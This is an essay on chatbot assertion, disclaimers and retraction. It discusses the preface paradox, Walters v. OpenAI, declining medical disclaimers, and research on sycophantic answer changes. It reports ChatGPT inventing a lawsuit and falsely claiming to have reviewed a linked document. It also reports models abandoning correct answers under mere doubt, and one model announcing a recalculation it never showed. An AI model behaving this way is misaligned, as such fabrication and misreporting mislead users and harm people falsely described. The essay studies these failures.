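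The third condition also excludes some human speakers. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for young children in any robust sense. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what they did today would then not be asserting anything, though the answer may be true and a parent may learn from it. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this, since toddlers are borderline speakers in other ways.

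### Something short of assertion

Williams and Bayne argue that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" is a borderline asserter, or what they call a proto-asserter, just as one who manages a few unsteady steps is a borderline walker. They think chatbots have some features of asserters in part, including states that resemble beliefs, and lack others. Unlike a thermometer, chatbots can explain and defend what they say and can switch between telling a story and answering a question.

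This would explain why the chatbot's reply sounds odd but less absurd than Moore's example. If the first half is only partly an assertion, it only partly represents the chatbot as believing the date, so the denial conflicts with it less. The claim has less force than a person's even without the denial. By denying any belief, the chatbot tells the student about this weakness but exaggerates it. If later systems have fuller beliefs and more at stake, the denial should become less true and the reply more absurd.

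Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can be partial. They argue that a speaker either promises, bets or asserts something or doesn't, and that half a bet is hard to make sense of. Williams and Bayne answer that children acquire the necessary abilities gradually, so a sharp boundary would be surprising. That is plausible for abilities, but it doesn't settle whether the student may hold the chatbot to the date, since partial responsibility is almost as hard to make sense of as half a bet.

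Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes a related argument against "quasi-assertion", the idea that chatbots pass on knowledge as people do even if they lack beliefs and intentions. Ordinary assertion is cooperative, and cooperating involves being disposed to take the other person's aims properly into account. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and says that anyone who shows it deserves respect in return. We owe chatbots no such respect, so they can't be showing it. If quasi-assertion requires cooperation, then chatbots can't do it, and if it doesn't, then it differs from how people pass on knowledge and is perhaps more like how a reliable clock does.

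The argument works only if we are sure that we owe chatbots nothing, and people who take the welfare of AI systems seriously would dispute that. If Almotahari is right, though, the denial is again a disclaimer. A clock with "This clock has no beliefs" printed on its face would be odd but not paradoxical, and its owner could still use it to tell the time. But the student can ask the chatbot how it knows the date and will usually get reasons, which a clock can't give.

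## "This assistant can make mistakes": the notice under every answer

The notice "This assistant can make mistakes" was under the student's text box before the student asked about the Opera House, and it will be there for the next question too. It describes the chatbot and doesn't mention the date, the architect or any other claim. "This may be wrong" at least refers to something the chatbot has just written.

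In 2023, the notice under ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." OpenAI quoted it in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in a lawsuit about a false answer. Users also saw a warning when they signed up or logged in. The terms of use, which they had to accept, mentioned "incorrect Output that does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Unlike the notice, the terms also told users to evaluate the accuracy of the output themselves, including by having a person review it.

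### The preface paradox

Suppose a historian writes a book containing 300 claims, checks each one carefully and believes them all. In the preface, the historian admits that the book contains mistakes, because books of that length always do. The 300 claims and this admission can't all be true, yet believing each one seems reasonable. David Makinson described this puzzle in 1965, and philosophers call it the preface paradox. If every claim independently has a 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent.

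The admission in the preface doesn't take back any particular claim. Let p1 be the claim that the Opera House opened in 1973, and p2 to p300 the other claims. With K for "the speaker knows that", as before:

K(p1 and not-(p1 and p2 and ... and p300)) → Kp1 and K(not-(p1 and p2 and ... and p300))

The right-hand side implies that at least one claim is false, but not that p1 is. If the only mistake is in p212, the historian can know when the Opera House opened and also know, from experience with other books, that there is a mistake somewhere. The preface therefore doesn't lead to the contradiction that Moore's sentence led to at this point.

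If the preface is true, the historian still can't know all 300 claims, since nobody can know a falsehood. Under the knowledge norm, at least one of the 301 assertions is therefore improper. The belief norm permits all of them, because the historian believes each one. The justification norm does too if someone can have good grounds for each claim without having good grounds for all of them together, as the 5 percent figure suggests.

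A chatbot's notice is even easier to reconcile with its answers. The historian admits that the book contains mistakes, but "can make mistakes" only means that mistakes are possible, so someone who had never made one could truthfully say it.

### Where the comparison fails

The admission is harmless to p1 only because the book contains so many other claims. If a leaflet made two claims and its author admitted that one was false, a reader would have no reason to rely on either. If it made only one claim, the admission would deny that claim. The notice covers everything the chatbot writes for anyone, so it gives a reader little reason to doubt the date. But "This answer contains a mistake" under a one-sentence reply would deny what the reply says.

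Readers also assume that a preface refers to a few slips. If the historian admitted that a third of the book's claims were false, readers would have to check the date of the Opera House elsewhere. The notice gives no error rate. The rate varies with the subject, but the notice is the same for a question about a famous building and one about a lawsuit filed last week.

The historian's confidence in each claim comes partly from having checked it. Nobody checks a chatbot's answers before users see them, and OpenAI's brief describes monitoring their accuracy as technically infeasible because the model writes them almost instantly. A chatbot may still have good grounds for a date, but the notice doesn't assure users that anyone has looked for those grounds.

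Authors also often write in the preface that any remaining errors are theirs alone. OpenAI's terms instead leave the work of finding errors to the user, as an author would by asking readers in the preface to check the book.

### What ChatGPT wrote about Mark Walters

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (May 2025), a Georgia court considered how such warnings affect a false claim. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had sued OpenAI for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement.

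On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Fred Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the legal complaint. According to OpenAI's brief, he first pasted sections of it into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and couldn't read documents.

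Riehl pasted the link again. This time ChatGPT apologised, wrote that it had reviewed the document and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked again, it named Mark Walters as the accused. Walters had never been the treasurer, and no such lawsuit existed. ChatGPT then supplied a paragraph from the imaginary complaint and the case number of an unrelated case.

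Riehl searched online and found nothing. He asked ChatGPT for news reports, and it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. Riehl never published it. When he challenged ChatGPT, it maintained that the complaint appeared "genuine".

The notice about inaccurate information was on the screen throughout.

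### How the court used the warnings

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. *Defamation in the AI Age*, an article by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists three independent grounds for the ruling.

| Ground | What the court found | Role of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts, and Riehl did not believe it | They were part of the reason to doubt it |
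| Fault | Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was careless, or that it knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored it | They were evidence that OpenAI had taken care |
| Damages | Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm | None |

When considering fault, the court credited OpenAI for its efforts to reduce false answers and for its "robust and recurrent warnings", in a passage quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

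The ground about meaning is closest to the philosophical question, because it concerns whether ChatGPT's words amounted to a factual claim. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's reasoning that a user with Riehl's experience, given the warnings he received, would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But a statement can need verification and still be a factual claim. If an anonymous caller tells a reporter that a treasurer stole money, the reporter should check before printing it, but the caller has still asserted it.

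General warnings also can't explain why the invented lawsuit in particular failed to state facts. The same notice appeared below the accurate summary in Riehl's previous conversation, and that summary still told him about the real complaint.

The court had better evidence, though. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that the court noted ChatGPT's statements that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the period when the foundation sued. Those statements gave Riehl reasons to doubt this summary that didn't apply to the earlier one. He also had the real complaint and could compare the summary with it.

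### A gossip with a badge

OpenAI's brief cited earlier cases in which courts had found that cautious wording kept a statement from being defamatory. In one case, the wording included "could" and "we believe", which hedge particular claims. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), Walters's lawyer replied that OpenAI had supplied only generic disclaimers, while ChatGPT presented the accusations as fact. This reply relies on the difference between a weakened assertion and a flat assertion with a disclaimer attached.

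The same brief compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but..." That is nearly a Moorean sentence, but it doesn't quite fit the brief's argument, because the gossip's opening words hedge one particular story. OpenAI's notice is more like a badge reading "I am sometimes wrong", worn by a gossip who then tells every story without hedging. Most people would still hold that gossip responsible for the stories.

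Walters also tried to use the warnings as evidence against OpenAI. The court treated him as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. His lawyer argued that a company that constantly warns about false output must know it is spreading falsehoods.

This argument fails because, as the preface paradox shows, knowing that some of your statements are false is different from suspecting a particular one. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the output about Walters. The court rejected a similar argument about negligence, reasoning that publishers aren't negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Otherwise, admitting in a preface that a book probably contains errors would be evidence against its author.

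The warnings were too general to show that OpenAI doubted the accusation, but they helped to show that Riehl should have. Both findings can be right, because Riehl had other reasons for doubt and OpenAI had none. On this reading, though, the notice was only a small part of why Riehl should have doubted the accusation. The law firm Benesch interprets the ruling more broadly, as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted the idea that reasonable readers would take the chatbot's statements as fact. Goldman points out that such lawsuits would be pointless if disclaimers were sufficient. He also thinks this lawsuit was too weak to offer much guidance.

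It is also unclear how much the warnings affected Riehl. Walters's brief quotes Riehl's testimony that he found the output "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting" Walters, a friend of many years. Riehl had read ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't use the internet, but disbelieved it because later answers suggested that it could. OpenAI's brief emphasises his testimony that he knew at once something was wrong. These accounts are partly compatible, since Riehl could see that the summary didn't match the complaint and still wonder whether ChatGPT had found another lawsuit.

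### Later cases

*Walters v. OpenAI* is one trial court's decision about a false claim that reached one well-informed reader. Haynes Boone lists situations the decision leaves open, such as an output that many people read or that someone believes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says customers left after seeing an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It is suing Google over the statement.

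In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). This resembles the proxy account of chatbot speech, on which the company is the speaker, except that the court imposed the role on Google. A speaker's warning about their own statements is like a preface, and readers don't usually think a preface frees its author from responsibility for the book. The ruling still leaves room to argue that a sufficiently clear warning changes what readers take the words to mean.

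In July 2026, Google also failed to get an American lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. The decision only lets the case continue. OpenAI lost at a similar stage against Walters in January 2024 and won the case the following year.

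An English court might reach the same result as the one in Georgia without relying on the warnings. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) explains that claimants in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader disbelieved the statement. Tedone also expects disclaimers to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. That seems right if the legal question is how a reasonable reader would understand an answer, since users can stop taking a notice seriously even if its wording stays the same.

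### What the notice does to a claim

The notice counts as a disclaimer on three of the four tests, as it did in the opening example. The date is still put forward as true, the notice doesn't clash with "indeed, I know that it opened in 1973", and it stays the same whatever the claim. Riehl also treated ChatGPT's claim as still put forward as true when he demanded an explanation for it, though he could see the notice.

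The remaining test is who is answerable, and that depends on who is complaining. Walters and the Munich publishers complained about false statements about themselves that appeared on other people's screens. Someone can be harmed in that way without using the chatbot or accepting its terms. The student has accepted the terms and seen the notice. If the date is wrong and the essay loses marks, the student can't sue for defamation, because the false statement was about a building. The clause about checking the output probably matters more here than anything the Georgia court decided. Even if that clause protects the company legally, the student can still reasonably complain that the chatbot got the date wrong.

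### Disclaimers inside medical answers

Some models also put disclaimers in the answers themselves, where they can vary. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models do this when answering medical questions. In early 2025, they asked 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 500 questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so "Ask your doctor" didn't count.

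| Year the models came out | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figures for individual models support the last row. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8 percent of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1 percent, an average of just under 1 percent. The rate also fell within companies. OpenAI's went from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5, and Google's went from 57.2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These comparisons matter because the table's starting figure comes from a single model, so the table alone could reflect differences between companies.

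The study's other headline figure looks wrong. Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9 percent of the mammograms, 68.8 percent of the X-rays and 26.0 percent of the skin images. Averaging these with the rates for the other three 2025 models gives 10.4 percent, about ten times the published figure. A misplaced decimal point would explain most of the gap. With the 10.4 percent average, the rate still fell by about half, and Gemini accounts for nearly all the remaining disclaimers.

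Sharma and colleagues tested the models through their programming interfaces rather than the public chat pages, so a patient using a chat page might have seen a standing notice under an answer that the study counted as having no disclaimer. The tests also ended in April 2025, well before GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

These disclaimers varied, but not in a way that would help a patient find mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but in 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be just as dangerous. With images, models gave more disclaimers when the picture showed something serious. That may encourage the right patients to see a doctor, but a diagnosis can be serious without being doubtful.

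More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers with images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern, because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it could be useful, but putting it in every answer would make it another standing notice, from which patients learn what kind of source they are using but not which answer to doubt. Still, "I am not a doctor" does add something to "I can make mistakes", because doctors also make mistakes but, unlike a model, can lose their licence for them.

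### Can a notice help someone who always sees it?

A notice that never changes can't show the student which answers are wrong, but it might prompt the student to check some answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the student has time to check 28. If the student picks 28 at random, they will find five or six wrong answers on average. If the student instead checks the 28 hedged answers from the earlier example, they will find 12, since the hedges appeared on 12 wrong answers and 16 right ones. The notice is much less efficient than selective hedges, but it still helps a student who would otherwise have checked nothing.

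This depends on whether people act on the notice. Riehl did check, though he was a journalist who had the complaint and knew the accused. Telling people that the source is unreliable may not be enough, since participants in the preprint on machine-generated language believed AI sentences even when they distrusted the source. But neither that study nor Kim and colleagues' medical experiment tested a notice. The warnings in the medical experiment were part of particular answers.

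Their design would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show everyone the same answers, half of them wrong, and put a notice on the screen for a randomly chosen group. They would need to record how often people checked the answers as well as how often they agreed, because a notice that only lowered agreement would make people reject right answers along with wrong ones, while one that made them check might lead them to reject mainly the wrong ones. The researchers should also bring the same people back after a month of daily use, because people may have stopped noticing the notice by then, even if it worked on the first day.

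### Is error the right thing to warn about?

David Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, thinks such notices identify the wrong problem. In his talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers*, Schlangen (2025) argued, much as Butlin and Viebahn do, that chatbots don't assert anything because nobody can sanction them. Instead, they produce what he calls assertion′, which can change what hearers believe but doesn't entitle them to believe it.

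Schlangen worries that users expect they can refer anyone who challenges a claim back to the chatbot, as they could to a person, and then find that they can't. "ChatGPT can make errors" doesn't warn them of this, because it suggests an ordinary speaker who is sometimes wrong. He would prefer something like "Trust the chatbot as much as you trust a conversation in a dream", or a comparison with an improvising actor who is playing someone talking to you.

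On this view, making chatbots more accurate would not solve the problem. A chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time would still offer no guarantee, and Schlangen thinks accuracy figures make sense only for trivia. He also thinks citing a source for every claim is not enough, because the chatbot may be wrong about what the source says.

The best reply is that people can learn from things they can't hold responsible. Nobody can sanction a thermometer, but it should still carry a notice such as "accurate to within two degrees". For a student who only wants to know when the Opera House opened, the chance of an error matters more than whether the chatbot has anything to lose. The comparison with a dream is also badly misleading about that chance, because a conversation in a dream is no evidence of when a building opened, whereas a good chatbot's answer is strong evidence.

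The reply works for forming beliefs but less well for defending them. When a teacher questions the date, the student can't settle the matter by saying that the chatbot is usually right, and a notice about mistakes doesn't warn of this. So Schlangen is right that the usual wording omits something, but his own suggestions omit how reliable the chatbot is. A notice could cover both: "Answers are often right, but nobody has checked this one, and you will have to defend it if you repeat it."

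Schlangen might object that this still makes the chatbot sound like a speaker. He also considers making chatbots legal persons, but points out that legal responsibility eventually falls on human beings, such as chief executives, and that none seems willing to accept it. The Munich court held Google responsible without its agreement. However, the ruling protects the people and businesses that false answers describe, and doesn't give the student anyone to refer the teacher to.

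## "You're right, I was wrong": taking an answer back

When Riehl challenged ChatGPT about the invented lawsuit, it stood by its answer. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake and drop a correct answer as soon as someone questions it.

Suppose the chatbot tells the student that the Opera House opened in 1975. The student pastes in a newspaper report of the opening ceremony, dated October 1973, and the chatbot replies, "You're right, I was wrong. It opened in 1973." In another conversation, the chatbot first gives the correct date. The student asks only "Are you sure?", and the chatbot replies, "You're right, I was wrong. It opened in 1975."

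The two replies differ only in the year. But a student who asks "Are you sure?" hasn't claimed anything, so the chatbot has nothing to agree with when it says "You're right". *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) calls the change after the newspaper report "rational-updating", because the model corrects a wrong answer when it gets relevant evidence. It calls the other change "unsupported-yielding", because the model drops a right answer without any new information from the user. These labels describe the model's reasons for changing its answer. They don't show whether the chatbot that yields to "Are you sure?" really takes its answer back or only says it does.

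### What a retraction withdraws

Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, describes retraction as a speech act that ends the normative effects of an earlier one, such as the duty to defend an assertion. Once the chatbot has taken back 1975, the student can't demand that it defend that date or cite the chatbot for it.

A retraction doesn't change what has already happened. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, imagine Shannon saying Albert will arrive in 15 minutes, then taking it back because he has texted that he is stuck at work. If Raymond sets the table anyway, she can't object that she never said Albert was coming soon. Nor does a retraction undo the claim's consequences. An essay the student has already handed in still contains the wrong date.

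People who deny having said something are not retracting it. After a newspaper report that Donald Trump had compared Scottish wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing caused an outcry, he tweeted that he had never said it. Caponetto points out that people who make such denials are trying to avoid responsibility for a claim, whereas people who retract a claim accept that they made it. They needn't admit fault, though. If you say "Tom is coming" because he promised to come to dinner, and his car then breaks down, you can take back what you said without having been careless in saying it.

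Caponetto also thinks that speakers can retract only acts they actually performed. If a fake priest conducts a wedding, a court can declare that there was never a marriage, but there is no marriage to end. Similarly, if Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots assert nothing, a chatbot that outputs "I was wrong" has no assertion to withdraw, and the words can only serve as a warning to the student not to rely on the earlier sentence.

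### Retracting and contradicting oneself

A speaker who says that it is raining and later says that it isn't has contradicted themselves, unless they say "I take that back" before the later claim. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues explain the difference by tracking which possibilities the people in a conversation still treat as open. In their example, Shannon says that it is raining, Albert remarks that they have a blue umbrella, and Shannon then looks out of the window and corrects herself.

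| Point in the conversation | Possibilities still open |
|---|---|
| At the start | Rain or dry, umbrella blue or not (four combinations) |
| After Shannon's claim that it is raining | Rain and blue, rain and not blue |
| After Albert's remark about the umbrella | Rain and blue |
| After Shannon's retraction | Rain and blue, dry and blue |
| After her new claim that it isn't raining | Dry and blue |

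If Shannon had said "It isn't raining" without retracting her first claim, she would have ruled out the only possibility left. Her retraction returns the conversation to the point before that claim, and the hearers then restore whatever they can of what was said afterwards. They can keep Albert's remark because it didn't depend on the rain.

When a chatbot retracts a claim, it should also retract any claims that depended on it. Suppose it wrote that construction began in 1959 and the building opened in 1975, so the work took 16 years. If it takes back the 1975 date, it should also take back the 16 years, but not the 1959 date.

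Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat a retraction as a proposal that hearers can reject. If a parent promises a pony and then takes the promise back, the child can answer, "You can't, you promised!" Caponetto thinks that only some retractions need the hearer's acceptance, while others only need the hearer to recognise them. Retractions of claims about dates seem to belong to the second group. The student can tell the chatbot that it was right the first time, but can't keep it committed to its original answer, 1973.

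### Must speakers take back what is false?

MacFarlane's *Retraction Rule* requires speakers to take back an earlier claim if it is not true as assessed from their present situation. Kneer and Marsili's *The truth about assertion and retraction* reviews experiments that test this rule. One is based on MacFarlane's example of a child who loves fish sticks and calls them tasty, but grows up to dislike them. Participants disagreed both that the child's claim was false and that the adult was required to take it back.

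Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin seemed to find some support for the rule. In their story, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and George then gets an email saying that Joe is in Berkeley. Participants thought it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, even though they didn't consider it false. But when Kneer repeated the experiment and asked whether she was *required* to take it back, participants said no.

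Kneer and Marsili conclude that truth is the aim of assertion, not a rule for it. A footballer who misses a penalty has failed without breaking the rules. Similarly, a speaker who makes a false claim in good faith has failed without breaking a rule, so retracting the claim is appropriate but not compulsory.

These experiments concern claims about taste and about what might be the case, so they are weak evidence about a plain factual error such as 1975. The setting may matter too. *Retraction in public settings* (2023) objects that earlier studies ignored the difference between public and private conversations. Kneer and Marsili report that its participants showed some agreement that speakers had to retract in public, for example when a basketball player they had called lousy then won an award, but suspect that fairness to the player influenced these answers.

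Even if speakers have no duty to retract, staying silent can make others trust them less. If Shannon knows for an hour that Albert is late and mentions it only when someone asks, people will be slower to rely on her next time.

### Models that notice their own mistakes

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied whether models take back wrong answers without being challenged. They asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separately. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer.

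The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took back only 1.5 to 26 percent of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the kind of question. When they did take an answer back, they were usually right to, since 77 to 99 percent of the retracted answers were wrong.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a probe on the models' activations for true and false answers to unrelated questions. The probe was poor at telling the models' own right answers from their wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers they would take back. They conclude that the probe measures what a model "believes" at that moment, which can conflict with the answer the same model gives when asked separately. When they shifted the activations towards "this is wrong", the models retracted more than 70 percent of all their answers, including right ones. Shifting the activations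 the other way almost eliminated retractions.

If the probe does measure something like belief, these models mostly stood by answers they believed when they gave them. That satisfies the belief norm, even though the answers were false and the models had the information to correct them.

Sometimes a model stopped too soon to take back a wrong answer. The Llama model ended its reply immediately after 74 percent of its answers to questions like the one about politicians. Adding the word "is" after the answer made it continue, and it then took back 57 percent of its wrong answers, up from 26 percent. Adding "is" did not help with questions about celebrities' parents. Training the model on examples of good retractions raised the share it took back for both kinds of question, to 85 and 90 percent.

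Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" before they answer. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

### What happens after "Are you sure?"

In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues showed that the question "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Later work often counted only how many right answers models gave up. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, also counted how many wrong answers they corrected. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then read, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how long their replies could be, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. These are the results for three of the models on a test of general knowledge:

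| Model | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
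| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

With room to reason, the Qwen models corrected far more of their mistakes, and the challenge made them more accurate overall. The gains for OLMo-2 could be due to chance.

Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then:

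change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B initially got 66 percent of answers right, so with long replies the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. If a model that gets 80 of 100 answers right had the same rates, and the student asked "Are you sure?" after every answer, the model would correct about 9 wrong answers and abandon about 11 right ones. The question can do more harm with a better model because there are more right answers to abandon.

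Two other studies found that pushback mostly does harm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 41.8 and 43.1 percent of their right answers under various kinds of pressure, but corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges without any content made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. These results may differ from Lee's partly because of how much the models could write, but the studies also used different models and questions.

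Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, because models change some answers when simply asked again. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers when the user had not objected.

Six of the models did the arithmetic problems, and two of them reacted to objections in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15 percent of replies when nobody objected, but in 70 to 91 percent after most of the polite objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of the replies with working ended on the right side. Haiku usually conceded without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, 98 percent of Haiku's replies without visible working switched to it, and Haiku gave up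 right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one reply, it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new, wrong value.

A user who states the opposite answer applies a different kind of pressure from one who only expresses doubt. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that the models most easily moved by a stated opinion were not generally those most easily moved by doubt. A stated opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 points, while mild doubt moved them by 5. A model that resists "I think it was 1975" may therefore still give in to "Are you sure?"

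### A retraction without a reason

The chatbot that abandons 1973 after "Are you sure?" does retract its answer. The student can no longer cite it for 1973, and if the student asked for evidence of that date, the chatbot could fairly reply that it had withdrawn the claim. A claim doesn't have to be false to be retracted. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues report Teresa Marques's view that people may take back true claims, sometimes for reasons unrelated to truth.

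Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg would probably object if the chatbot's later behaviour didn't fit its retraction. They describe a tech mogul who says that women don't make good programmers, retracts this under pressure and continues to hire only men. In their view, the retraction fails. Caponetto disagrees, because a reporter who later asked the mogul for evidence that women are bad programmers would be asking about a claim the mogul no longer makes. The hiring instead casts doubt on the mogul's stated reason for retracting, "I was wrong to generalize." Similarly, if the chatbot answers "1973" whenever the student asks in a new conversation, that is reason to doubt its "I was wrong", but it still withdrew its answer in the first conversation.

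Moore's paradox helps to distinguish withdrawing a claim from giving the reason for withdrawing it. "I take back what I said about 1973, but I still believe it" makes sense if the speaker has realised that they can't support the date. But "I was wrong about 1973, but I still believe it" is absurd, because the speaker is asserting that the date is false while claiming to believe it.

The chatbot's fault in the "Are you sure?" conversation is therefore that, while retracting its answer, it asserts that 1973 was wrong and that the right year is 1975. Both claims are false, and the student's question gave it no grounds for either, so they break the knowledge norm and the justification norm. It could have avoided this by checking the date and standing by it, or by answering, "I can't confirm it, so don't rely on me for the date."

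Low confidence doesn't fully explain such reversals. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2's long replies also opened with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize" but kept the correct answer 80 percent of the time. A student who stopped reading after "You're right" would think the chatbot had withdrawn 1973 when it was about to repeat that answer.

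### Are chatbot apologies empty?

Chatbots often add "I'm sorry" when they take something back. *Chatbot apologies* argues that these words are empty. In a serious apology, the speaker accepts responsibility, expresses regret and commits to doing better. According to the paper, chatbots have no regret to express, and many keep no memory of a conversation once it ends, so they can't resolve to behave differently.

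They also apologise without checking whether they did anything wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user opens a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier wrong answer cost them $130. Copilot replies that it is "really sorry" and only then asks what the topic was. The paper compares such apologies to a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering your call.

Treating the exchange as make-believe, as Mallory does, doesn't make the apology genuine either. A student can learn about a real building by pretending that the chatbot is telling them a date, but if they pretend that it is sorry, they learn only about an imaginary character.

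The argument is convincing about regret, but a retraction doesn't require regret. In "Sorry, I was wrong. It opened in 1973", the student can ignore "sorry" and still learn that the chatbot has withdrawn the earlier date. Even the apology could be informative if it came more often after wrong answers than after right ones. *Chatbot apologies* allows that future systems might do this, for example by refusing to apologise when they have made no mistake.

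For now, it matters whether the user prompted the admission. Most of the answers that Yang and Jia's models took back unprompted were wrong, although many of the answers in their test were wrong to begin with. When the student keeps asking "Are you sure?", an accurate model may change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The student should take an unprompted "Sorry, that's wrong" seriously, but if the model says it after a challenge that gave no reason, the student should look the date up before accepting the new one.

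### Can a later hedge take an answer back?

Suppose the chatbot writes, "It opened in 1973. I'm not certain, though." Caponetto would call the second sentence an *amendment*, which adjusts the strength of an earlier act without cancelling it. Here it weakens the chatbot's claim. An amendment can also strengthen an act, as when a police captain in the film *Gone Baby Gone* makes a request by saying "I'm asking you" and then "I'm begging you."

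An amendment differs from a retraction in what the chatbot can write next without contradicting itself. After "Scratch that", it can say that the building opened in 1975. After "I'm not certain, though", that date would conflict with the earlier one, and the student would wonder which the chatbot meant.

A retraction and a hedge both reopen the possibility that the Opera House didn't open in 1973, but after the hedge, 1973 is still the chatbot's best answer. The table about the rain and the umbrella can't represent this difference because it shows only which possibilities are open, not how likely they are.

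A later remark can be strong enough to retract a claim without a phrase like "I take that back". If the chatbot writes, "It opened in 1973. Actually, I have no idea when it opened," it has retracted the date, because it can no longer defend it even as a guess. In the Moorean answer discussed earlier, by contrast, the chatbot denied knowing the date but then repeated it.

Sometimes a weakened claim is as useless for the purpose at hand as a withdrawn one. A careful nurse who reads "The dose is 50 milligrams. I'm not certain, though" won't give the drug. But the nurse can still compare the figure with the label and ask why the chatbot suggested it.

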